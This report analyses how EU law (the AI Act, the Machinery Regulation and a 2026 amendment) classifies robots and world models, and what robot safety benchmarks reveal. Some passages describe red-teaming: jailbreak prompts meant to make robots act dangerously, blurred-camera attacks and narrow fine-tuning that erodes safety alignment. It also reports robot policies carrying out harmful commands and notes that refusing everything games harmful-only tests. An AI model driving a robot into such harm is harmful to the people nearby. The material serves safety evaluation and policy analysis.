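If a lane assistant is a safety component, driving software clearly is too. Public authorities must approve a new type of car before its maker can sell it, which fits the Commission's description of enhanced scrutiny before sale. The road-traffic entry in Annex III is unlikely to bring a private car under the Act's direct requirements, because the Commission's draft limits that entry to systems for critical operators.

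A delivery drone's navigation software is also a safety component, because an error could make the drone fall on someone. But EU drone law requires certification only for riskier aircraft and operations, so some drones may not meet the assessment condition. The amendment added the duty to take account of the Act's requirements to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation. As worded, this duty covers all AI safety components, whether or not they are high-risk. Future aviation rules could therefore include similar requirements even for a drone that Article 6(1) does not cover.

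### A robot that rates workers

Annex III includes AI systems for monitoring and evaluating the performance and behaviour of people at work. A warehouse robot has this purpose if its software ranks workers by how quickly they fill boxes, but not if it films them only to avoid hitting them.

The exemptions in Article 6(3) will rarely apply, because they exclude systems that profile people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which includes the automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. A manager making the final decision doesn't by itself exempt a tool either. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision. The Commission's draft guidelines also cover freelancers and platform workers, according to Mondaq.

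Suppose the robot only records times and a cloud service turns them into a ranking. Under the European Commission's rule on split systems, the two count as one high-risk system if they are set up to work together for this purpose.

The outcome is less clear if one AI system both ranks workers and steers the robot. The system might be high-risk under Article 6(1) as a safety component of machinery, and Article 2(2) would then exclude it from most of the Act. But it is also high-risk under Article 6(2) as a tool for evaluating workers, and Article 2(2) does not mention Article 6(2). The amendment specifies which assessment procedure to follow when Annex III overlaps with Section A, but not what happens when it overlaps with Section B. It would be strange if a company could avoid the rules on monitoring workers by adding a steering function, so a court would have good reason to apply both sets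 of rules.

### A world model that trains or tests another system

Suppose a company uses a world model to generate practice scenes for its surgical robot. Adding an interface turns the model into a simulator, which is an AI system. But the simulator is not a medical device, and it is not a component of the robot because it never becomes part of the machine. It therefore falls outside the definition of a safety component, even if its errors are dangerous. For example, if simulated tissue is tougher than real tissue, the robot may learn to press too hard.

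The Act still affects the simulator indirectly. The surgical robot's provider must ensure that its training, validation and testing data meet the Act's quality criteria, and those data can include scenes the simulator generates.

If another company supplies the simulator, the amended Article 25(4) also matters. It requires suppliers of models, tools or services "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system" to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This probably covers simulators, because Recital 88 mentions tools for training and testing models. Tools other than general-purpose models are exempt if they are publicly available under a free and open-source licence. The amendment also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

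The data rules and Article 25 do not apply to a simulator for a self-driving car, because Article 2(2) excludes them for high-risk systems in Section B products. The developer of a world model could therefore be required to help a maker of surgical robots but not a carmaker that uses the same model.

The simulator's classification can change with its use. If the surgical robot runs the world model during an operation to predict how tissue will move, the model is part of the robot's control system and the failure test applies. If a medical school uses the simulator to grade trainee surgeons, it may be high-risk under the education section of Annex III, which covers the evaluation of learning outcomes.

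### The general household humanoid

A household humanoid might fold laundry, guide someone through exercises after a stroke, play with a child and record how fast a cleaner works. If it is sold only as a laundry robot, its maker has good grounds to say that it is not a medical device, a toy or a tool for managing workers.

This strategy does not work for the safety-component test. A humanoid that could drop a pan of boiling water endangers people no matter how its maker describes it. Whether it is high-risk under Article 6(1) then depends on whether the law for that type of product, usually machinery law, requires an independent assessment.

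A narrow description does more to keep a system out of Annex III, where the intended purpose decides the classification. The European Commission would look at everything the provider publishes, including manuals, advertising, contracts and terms of service. If these present a system as suitable for a broad range of tasks and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. For example, a company that forbids customers to use its humanoid to manage staff could not rely on that prohibition if its promotional video shows the robot timing hotel cleaners.

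This approach is sensible when a provider's marketing is contradictory, since Article 3(12) includes promotional material in its definition of intended purpose. It is more doubtful when a provider advertises a "helper for any task" and never mentions staff. The Act distinguishes the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the Commission's draft comes close to using foreseeability to expand the purpose. The approach could also make almost any unrestricted assistant high-risk, because a humanoid robot with a language model can fold shirts and also compare job applications.

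The rule also has less effect on product laws, because the Commission accepts that the AI Act does not extend those laws to new products. Medical device law therefore determines whether a humanoid that helps with stroke exercises is a medical device, even if the AI Act would treat the exercises as an intended use.

A maker can satisfy the draft by describing clear limits on the robot's use in all its materials. The draft does not require the robot to refuse the excluded tasks, so two identical humanoids could be classified differently because only one maker's materials describe those limits clearly. Technical limits would be more convincing evidence of a narrow purpose, and the final guidelines could include this point.

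New skills can change a robot's classification after it is sold. Under the Commission's draft, a software update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk in its own right. If the maker later sold a download that let the humanoid evaluate cleaners, the maker could not rely on the robot's original description to avoid a high-risk classification.

Customers can change the purpose too. A hotel that reprogrammed a laundry humanoid to rate its cleaners would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1). The original maker would normally have to give the hotel technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the robot must not be turned into a high-risk system. A family that used the same robot for stroke exercises would probably have no duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal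 purposes.

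## The separate rules for robots that are machinery

Most robots sold in the EU are machinery, so their main safety rules are in a product law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), rather than in the AI Act. This law, usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines with and without AI, from circular saws to warehouse vehicles, and its definitions do not mention robots.

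### What counts as machinery

Machinery is a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. The parts must also form a unit "for a specific application". Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, finds it hard to imagine a physical robot that doesn't meet this definition. Factory arms, warehouse vehicles and hospital delivery robots all meet it. A robot that lacks only the software for its planned application is also machinery, so a company cannot avoid the rules by shipping a humanoid robot before its software.

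A bare robot arm is often "partly completed machinery", which cannot do a specific job by itself and is intended only for building into something else. The company that adds the gripper and sets up the work cell then becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine. A general-purpose humanoid that can start work on delivery is not intended only as a part of another machine, so its maker would have a weak case for claiming the same status on the grounds that the robot has no single application.

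The Regulation excludes cars, aircraft, machines designed for the military or police, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. Recital 18 of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this exclusion easily. A humanoid that carries boiling pans around a kitchen is a doubtful case, because the Regulation does not define "household appliance".

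Under Recital 17, the Regulation covers road vehicles that have no EU approval law of their own, but not the risks of driving on public roads. For a delivery robot, it therefore covers the risk of a parcel lid trapping someone's fingers, but it may not cover a collision with a pedestrian if a pavement counts as part of a public road.

### How the maker must design the robot

The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, in which it defines the robot's intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe injuries would be. It must remove hazards through the design where possible, then add guards or sensors, and rely on warnings only for the risks that remain. For a robot that carries crates, this means lowering the top speed before adding a fence, and adding a fence before relying on a warning sign. The assessment must also cover planned software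 updates.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the safety requirements, including those for control systems. Errors in the control logic, hardware faults, lost connections and foreseeable attacks must not lead to hazardous situations. The robot must not start unexpectedly, ignore a stop command or drop what it is holding.

Nobody could prove that a neural network with billions of parameters meets this standard for every possible input. Under the Regulation, if an objective cannot be met given the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A common solution is to place a simpler controller between the network and the motors to limit speed and force whatever the network outputs.

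Extra rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. They must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must also allow data on safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year. Mahler points out that users, rather than manufacturers, often decide what a robot does and where. The robot's permitted space may also have to change when someone fits a new arm, and he expects standards to specify how.

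The manufacturer must consider the risks of contact with people, both when a robot only shares a room with workers and when it interacts with them. The manufacturer must address psychological stress as well as injury, so a tall robot's effect on hospital patients is relevant. Where relevant, a self-evolving robot must also explain to its operators what it is going to do and why. A planner that outputs text could do this, but a policy model that outputs only movements would need other software to do so.

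An autonomous mobile robot must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Where relevant, it also needs a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, start it or send it to a safe position. The robot must not be able to operate while this function is inactive. Supervision need not be continuous, and Mahler notes that the Regulation does not specify how companies should staff it. One person might therefore watch many delivery robots if alerts arrive in time.

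### When an independent body must check the robot

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions. According to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, an independent body must always assess products in Part A. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

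Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machines with built-in systems of this kind, but the independent body assesses only those systems.

A learned system is therefore in Part A only if it both evolves and performs a safety function. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure, such as stopping a robot arm when someone approaches. This is narrower than the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which also covers parts whose failure endangers people. A policy model that controls a tomato-picking arm does not perform a safety function if a separate controller keeps the arm away from people, even if the model continues to learn. The maker can avoid an independent assessment by leaving safety to conventional software, which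 is often the safer design.

### Are frozen weights "self-evolving"?

Suppose a robot maker uses a large policy model to keep the robot's arm away from people. It trained the model on recorded demonstrations and then froze the weights, so they do not change as the robot operates. It is unclear whether this model counts as "self-evolving", because the Regulation does not define the term and its preamble supports both answers.

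*Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, by the testing company Intertek, argues for a broad reading, under which a system counts as self-evolving if it is inherently adaptable, regardless of when it learned. On this reading, a model with fixed parameters "may still be considered" self-evolving if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but Recital 54 gives the reading some support. The recital justifies independent assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of such systems, and a network with fixed parameters can have all four.

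Recital 55 supports the opposite reading, because it exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The frozen model can no longer learn, so it meets the first half of this description. It is less clear whether the model meets the second half, because nobody programmed its movements directly.

The narrow reading is better. If every trained network were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" in Annex I would add nothing to "machine learning". The safety requirements also refer to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour after sale, which make little sense for a model that stays the same. The dangers in Recital 54 are a good reason to test frozen models carefully, but they do not make those models self-evolving.

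However, freezing the weights does not always keep a robot's behaviour fixed. Gemini 2.0, for instance, could follow a few demonstrations included in its input without any change to its weights. A robot that stores such demonstrations and uses them later could behave differently over time.

| How the learned safety system works | Self-evolving? |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights, no memory of earlier tasks | Probably not |
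| Frozen weights, but stored examples change its behaviour | Arguable, since "partially" is enough |
| The maker retrains it, tests the new version and installs it as an update | Probably not |
| It retrains itself during use, without a person's approval | Yes |

The answer also affects which robots will have to meet the AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law. Those requirements will cover only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), which depends on independent assessment. If a frozen system built into a robot needs no such assessment, the requirements probably won't apply to it. A frozen person detector sold separately could still be high-risk because devices that detect people are in Part B, and under the Commission's draft guidelines the option of self-assessment makes no difference. It is hard to see why the same camera and network should face lighter rules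 when the robot maker builds them itself.

The Commission could resolve this by changing Annex I. One ground for adding a product to Part A is a serious potential risk combined with uncertainty about how to assess a new technology, and large policy models could meet it. Member states had to supply accident data by July 2025, and the Commission then had a year to analyse them and propose changes, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *MEG meeting minutes* (2025). Accident data from before 2025 can reveal little about robots that reached factories later. A guide to the Regulation could also help. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the Commission has released draft chapters on the safety requirements, though the drafts may still change.

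### What the 2026 amendment did

The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Without this change, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to high-risk AI in robots alongside those of machinery law. In Recital 42, the European Union justifies the move by citing the possible overlap between the two laws and the "specific nature" of the machinery sector.

Article 3 of the amendment contains the replacement. It requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on:

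- risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Chapter III, Section 2)
- quality management and the storage of logs (Articles 17 and 19)
- monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73)

The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by another two, so the Commission should notify them by about 2 April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If the delegated act is late, the amendment does not make the AI Act's own requirements apply in the meantime.

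Until machinery law has its own AI standards or common specifications, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements in Annex III. This is of little use so far, because Annex III does not yet contain those requirements and the only harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management.

### A humanoid sold in March 2027

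Suppose a company sells its first warehouse humanoid in March 2027. The robot has a general-purpose planner, talks to workers, and uses a frozen network to detect people in its path.

| Rules | Do they apply in March 2027? |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements of the Machinery Regulation | Yes |
| Independent assessment of the person detector | Probably not, if it is built in and does not evolve |
| High-risk requirements of the AI Act | No |
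| Corresponding requirements in machinery law | Not until the delegated act applies |
| Duty to let workers know they are talking to an AI | Yes, unless this is obvious |
| AI Act duties of the planner's provider | Yes |

The humanoid is still regulated during this period. If it crushes a worker's hand because its network mistook the hand for a glove, the manufacturer cannot argue in its defence that the AI requirements are still to come. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, confirms that the essential safety requirements apply in full even without harmonised standards for AI. The manufacturer does not yet have to meet detailed rules on matters such as training data. If the detector's training data included few wheelchair users, an authority would have to rely on the general rule that control errors must not create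 hazards.

The delegated act will probably affect the humanoid sooner than a comparable change would affect a surgical robot. If a company sells one unit before the AI Act's deadline, later units of the same design are exempt from the Act's own requirements. They are not exempt from those in machinery law, which normally apply to each unit when the company places it on the market. Unless the delegated act sets a transition period, a humanoid built to the 2027 design would have to meet the new requirements if sold after they began to apply.

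A customer who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot can also take on the manufacturer's duties. A warehouse may do this by installing software that the manufacturer did not foresee, if the software creates a new hazard. The test is whether the robot now needs new guards that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong. A program for carrying boxes down stairs could meet this test, while one for folding them might not.

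The duty to inform workers about the AI may become less certain in August 2028, when classification under Article 6(1) begins. If one high-risk system both steers the humanoid and talks to people, Article 2(2), read literally, would exempt it from the transparency rule, as it could for cars.

### The general-purpose model inside the robot

The planner's provider keeps its duties under Articles 53 and 55 after the move to Section B, because Article 2(2) limits the Act only for high-risk AI systems and does not mention models.

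The best argument for the opposite view is in Recital 42, which refers to limiting the application of the AI Act "to those machines". A robot includes the model that controls it, so a company that sells the model only inside its own robots might argue that every duty triggered by selling the robot no longer applies.

But a recital cannot extend an exception beyond the article it explains, and this one is meant to avoid overlap. Machinery law has no rules on copyright or summaries of training content, so those duties do not overlap with it. The delegated act is not required to replace Articles 53 and 55 either. If the move had ended the duties in those articles, it would have created the kind of legal gap that Recital 42 is meant to avoid. The exemption therefore covers the robot's AI system but not the general-purpose model inside it.

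A robot maker can therefore normally expect technical information from the provider of a general-purpose planner under Article 53, but will have to secure it by contract from the supplier of a narrow policy model. Article 25(4), the AI Act's separate rule on supplier cooperation, no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and the delegated act does not have to reproduce it.

### The dispute over the move

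AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and reports that negotiators reached the deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. The main argument for the change was that it would avoid duplication. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes a risk of "dual compliance obligations" for AI safety components under the original Act. EUROGIP adds that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the whole machine. This matters in a sector where about 98 per cent of companies are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's preamble.

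The saving is probably smaller than this suggests. As Mahler explains, the original AI Act already let manufacturers assess an AI safety component through the procedure in machinery law. The duplication was in the requirements. Both laws required human oversight, for example. Machinery law also provides for storing data on safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires providers to keep event logs for at least six months. A single set of rules would remove such differences, but lawmakers could also have aligned the two laws without moving machinery.

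Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it is not on the list of provisions that the delegated act must reflect. Trade unions have reason to be concerned that, if the delegated act leaves this requirement out, a warehouse could introduce a robot with a high-risk safety system without giving this notice. National employment law may require the warehouse to consult workers anyway. Rules for monitoring or rating workers should still apply, because they come from a different part of the AI Act.

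One concern for consumer groups is that the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, while the delegated act will add only "health and safety requirements". The difference may be small for a person detector, since one that often misses wheelchair users is both discriminatory and dangerous. It could matter more for a household humanoid whose safety cameras record family life, because people would have to rely on data protection law to protect their privacy.

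EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations rather than eliminate them, but adds that the result will depend on the content of the delegated act. That is a fair assessment, because lawmakers have promised protection "consistent" with the AI Act but left the Commission to decide what this means for a robot.

### Robot safety standards and their tests

Machinery law sets objectives and leaves most test methods to standards. Following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the European Commission has published the standard's reference. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group was still expecting the first decision to publish references under the new Regulation. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request* asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Regulation, but its text is preliminary.

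The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot itself and its installation and use in a work cell. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work close to people, including limits on how hard they may press on different parts of the body. To test whether a robot stays within these limits, an engineer places a measuring device where a hand or chest might be, runs the robot into it, and records the force and pressure. The earlier guidance set a limit of 140 newtons for clamping a hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.

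ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. Its tests of person detection use cylinders instead of people. One is 20 centimetres in diameter and lies across the robot's path, like a person on the floor, and a thinner one stands upright, like a leg. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as household assistants.

These tests suit a robot with fixed behaviour better than one controlled by a large policy model. The contact test measures how hard the arm presses in the chosen position, but a policy model may move the arm differently when the lighting or the instruction changes. Engineers therefore often verify a conventional safety controller that enforces the limits.

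That controller has to be very reliable. Performance level "d" of ISO 13849, a general standard for safety controls, is common in robotics and allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. To demonstrate this by operation alone with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one robot running continuously. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of conventional hardware from component data and the circuit design, but no comparable calculation exists for the errors of a neural network.

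Humanoids also have to stay upright. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, whereas brakes can hold an industrial arm in place. The Machinery Regulation normally requires machines to cut power to their motors after a stop, but it allows the power to stay on if the control system monitors the stop. An emergency stop must not create new risks, and it may trigger protective movements. A humanoid could therefore kneel before it switches off.

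ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. Until it is available, the maker of a humanoid robot has to combine existing standards with its own tests, such as cutting the power while the robot carries a full crate down a ramp.

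## What tests of robot models and world models can and cannot show

Developers can test whether a model recognises danger, refuses harmful instructions, moves a robot safely and predicts the physical world correctly. A model can do well at one of these and badly at the others. For example, if a user tells a household robot to put a power bank on a hot stove, the robot's planner may be able to explain why the battery could catch fire and still send the command to the arm. Another robot may refuse this request but burn someone while carrying out a harmless one. A developer who tests the stove request in a world model will miss the fire risk if simulated batteries never burn.

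Tests designed for language models can cover recognition and part of refusal, because a model can answer in text, but they show much less about movement.

### Recognising danger

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general language models understand physical danger. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, extends the one that *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced in March 2025. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models they tested. They used generative models to create texts, images and short videos from hospital reports of real injuries in the United States and from typical limits on what robots can do. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

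| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Size | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 319 scenarios | Choose the most likely injury from four options | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Video | 287 videos | Recognise the risk and the last moment to prevent an injury | Risk recognition 27% below text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% below for GPT-5 |
| Images with a robot's limits | 164 images | Point only to objects the robot can handle safely | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

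The text result is good, since guessing would give 25 per cent. But the best models scored only 74 per cent at judging whether an action would increase, reduce or remove a risk, or leave it unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also off by an average of 0.75 seconds when estimating the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury, which is long enough for a hand moving at one metre per second to travel 75 centimetres.

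Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, so its scores are out of date. The gap between text and video is still instructive, because anyone who saw only the text results would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's ability to spot danger on video.

Jindal and colleagues also trained an earlier Gemini Robotics planner on 200 extra examples, after which it broke fewer limits than any other model they tested. This suggests developers can reduce this weakness with little extra training data. However, the same process generated both the training examples and the test, so the gain may be smaller in real scenes.

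The questions in ASIMOV-2.0 are separate from one another, whereas a robot's actions change the situation it faces next. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, therefore describes static language-model tests as useful but limited. A model that identifies a hot pan in a photograph may lose track of it after the robot turns towards the sink.

### Refusing a harmful instruction

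King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes tests of language models in everyday robot scenarios, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Lindahl (2025), writing about the same study for Carnegie Mellon University, says the researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

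This result shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are. A model that wrongly approved 1 per cent of harmful commands would still have a 95 per cent chance of approving at least one in a list of 300.

Google DeepMind has published results for a newer test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which contains 1,500 prompts designed to make a robot act dangerously. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports a safety rate of 98.8 per cent for a system that used Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 73.5 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. If each prompt counted once, that is about 18 unsafe results for the first system and almost 400 for the second.

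This is a large improvement, though the figures are the company's own. A hostile user can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 70 per cent.

Text tests cannot reveal a weakness that a robot's cameras create. Robocurve, a company that evaluates physical AI, found that robots crossed its threshold for acceptable risk in 27 per cent of tests, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. The figure rose to 88 per cent when testers blurred the camera images. Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد* adds that the model Gemini 3.8 Flash refused one dangerous task on safety grounds but carried out two others. Neither news report gives the number of trials, so the percentages may be imprecise.

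A robot that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that contained only harmful requests. A useful test also has to include harmless requests and cases where the robot should ask for help. Parada describes a Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that covers some of this. It measures whether a planner refuses unsafe commands to other software, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain.

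### Safety knowledge and robot behaviour

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) paired harmless tasks with dangerous ones that need almost the same movements. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on either a tray or a stove. A robot that can put it on the tray should also be physically able to put it on the stove, so the comparison helps to distinguish caution from inability.

The researchers trained four robot policy models on 1,000 demonstrations of harmless tasks and tested them in simulation on ten pairs of tasks, each with a harmless and a dangerous version. As the models improved at the harmless versions, they also completed the dangerous versions more often. The researchers then tested one of the models, Physical Intelligence's π0, on a real robot arm with five groups of tasks and 100 trials per instruction. They used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, and an operator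 stood by with an emergency stop.

| Training of π0 | Harmless tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless demonstrations only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Harmless demonstrations and examples of refusal | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Before the refusal training, π0 was almost as likely to complete a dangerous task as a harmless one. Afterwards it completed two of 500 dangerous tasks and was no worse at the harmless ones. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks that looked alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. On the real arm, π0 did not complete the dangerous handover in any of 100 trials, so the physical test did not reproduce the weakness found in simulation.

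Counting only completed tasks can make a clumsy robot look safe. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded how often a robot came close to completing the dangerous act, even if it then dropped the object. In one simulated electrical task, the model NORA completed the act slightly less often than another model, VLA-Adapter (34 against 36 per cent), but came close much more often (62 against 46 per cent).

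Chen and colleagues also showed the scenes and instructions to Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, which identified every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards. They suggest that policy models may inherit similar knowledge of hazards, and that training on movements may then suppress or bypass it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because Qwen was a separate model from the policies. A stronger test would be to ask the language model inside the policy the same questions before and after robot training, and compare its answers with the robot's movements.

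*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) measures how policy models respond internally to videos of dangerous situations and compares those responses with signs of avoidance in the movements the models generate. The internal responses were stronger in the parts that process images and language. This fits the idea that a model can register danger without acting on it. But the responses also depended on visual changes and how far the video had played, so they are not a pure measure of danger.

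Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety, and text-only tests can underestimate the damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the same family and size as the language model in π0.7, on a narrow set of harmful examples. Its misalignment score was about 71 in tests that included images, but only 41 in text-only tests. Robot demonstrations are usually harmless, so training on them may not have the same effect. The result is still a good reason to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning and to include images in them.

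### Moving safely

A robot can injure someone by the way it moves even when the request it is carrying out is harmless. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) presents a benchmark of 66 basic scenarios in 13 safety categories, which cover physical interaction, instructions and perception. Changes to the layout or appearance of a scene reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in the wording of an instruction. A tester who varied only the wording, which is easy to do with a language model, would therefore miss the larger reductions in safety.

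Simulated tests of this kind are repeatable and endanger nobody, but *From bits to atoms* warns that their safety scores do not necessarily apply to real robots. For example, if the simulator resets the scene after a collision, the test does not show that a real robot could recover from one.

Google DeepMind's models can detect a person who enters the robot's working area, and are designed to stop when this happens. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A model that scores well at detecting people therefore does not replace a separate safety controller.

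Large comparisons on real robots mostly measure ability. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compared seven robot policies in more than 600 paired trials at seven academic institutions. Evaluators ran two policies on the same task and judged which did better, without knowing which policy was which. The tasks and rooms varied, and the researchers found that the resulting rankings were more accurate than those from conventional tests at one site.

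A ranking does not show how often even the best policy endangers someone. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, notes that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. This makes it hard to tell whether two policies with similar ranks really differ. Another survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), finds that safety benchmarks in general have not kept pace with the abilities of robot policy models.

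### Why one model scores differently on different robots

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from advanced AI models, has tested language models on several kinds of robot. Anthropic reports that newer models got better at keeping a four-legged robot upright and walking, but improved less at balancing a humanoid. When the models controlled a robot arm through low-level commands, they completed the full task in at most 5.5 per cent of attempts. They did better when they could use ready-made policy models for the movements. A score therefore depends on the robot's body and control software as well as on the language model.

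Some robot bodies are harder to control than others. Parada describes a robot hand with five fingers and 22 independent movements, while an ordinary gripper only opens and closes its two fingers. The hand can hold an object in more ways, which also gives it more ways to drop the object. Camera placement also matters, because a wrist camera can show a grip that the robot's arm hides from an overhead camera.

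The correct answer to a safety question can also depend on the robot's body. In one ASIMOV-2.0 example, a robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm, needs both arms for 10 to 20 kilograms, and must not lift anything heavier. Picking up a 15-kilogram box with one arm would be a mistake for this robot, although a stronger one could do it safely. The shape and type of gripper caused particular difficulty, accounting for 26 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and 20 per cent of GPT-5's.

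Developers can adapt a model to a new body with a few demonstrations, but evidence about safety doesn't transfer as easily as a skill. If one arm has twice the moving mass of another, it carries twice the energy at the same speed, so the same movement can cause a worse injury. RoboArena used a single type of robot, so its rankings might also change on a humanoid.

### Predicting the physical world

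A world model can generate convincing video with incorrect physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures this directly with 40 controlled tasks on subjects such as mechanics, optics and fluids. The researchers generated 1,280 videos with eight models, four for each task with each model. They first checked whether the objects stayed consistent and visible enough to measure, then compared the motion with physical criteria.

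A pendulum is a simple case. For small swings, the time it takes to swing back and forth is:

T = 2π √(L / g)

Here L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If a video shows two pendulums and one is four times as long as the other, the longer one should take twice as long to swing. A tester can check this ratio without knowing the real size of anything in the video.

Other benchmarks compare generated videos with recordings of real events. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* criticises this approach in an earlier benchmark, Physics-IQ, because the score depends on the quality of the recordings and how well the two videos line up. A generated ball could obey the laws of motion and still lose points for bouncing slightly to the left of the recorded one.

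*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests one physical concept at a time so that a developer can see what caused a failure. It found that every video-based world model it tested lacked the physical consistency needed to simulate real interactions reliably.

A model that passed all these tests would still need further testing for robotics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* gives the model a first image and a written description, but no robot movements. A model could predict a falling ball correctly and still get the effect of a gripper's squeeze wrong.

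### When a world model is the test environment

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model used to test robot policies should reproduce their ranking, success rates and risks. The evidence so far is strongest for rankings.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to respond to robot movements. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. For ordinary scenes, they used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

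They also edited the scenes to add unfamiliar objects, distractions or backgrounds. Under these changes, the best policy's simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the simulated success rate were always half the real one, the correlation would still be a perfect 1.

The Veo simulator also helped find dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The researchers reproduced both failures with real props. The simulator doesn't have to predict failure rates accurately for this use, because a physical test can confirm each suspected problem. But if the search finds nothing, the policy may still be dangerous in ways the simulator cannot reproduce.

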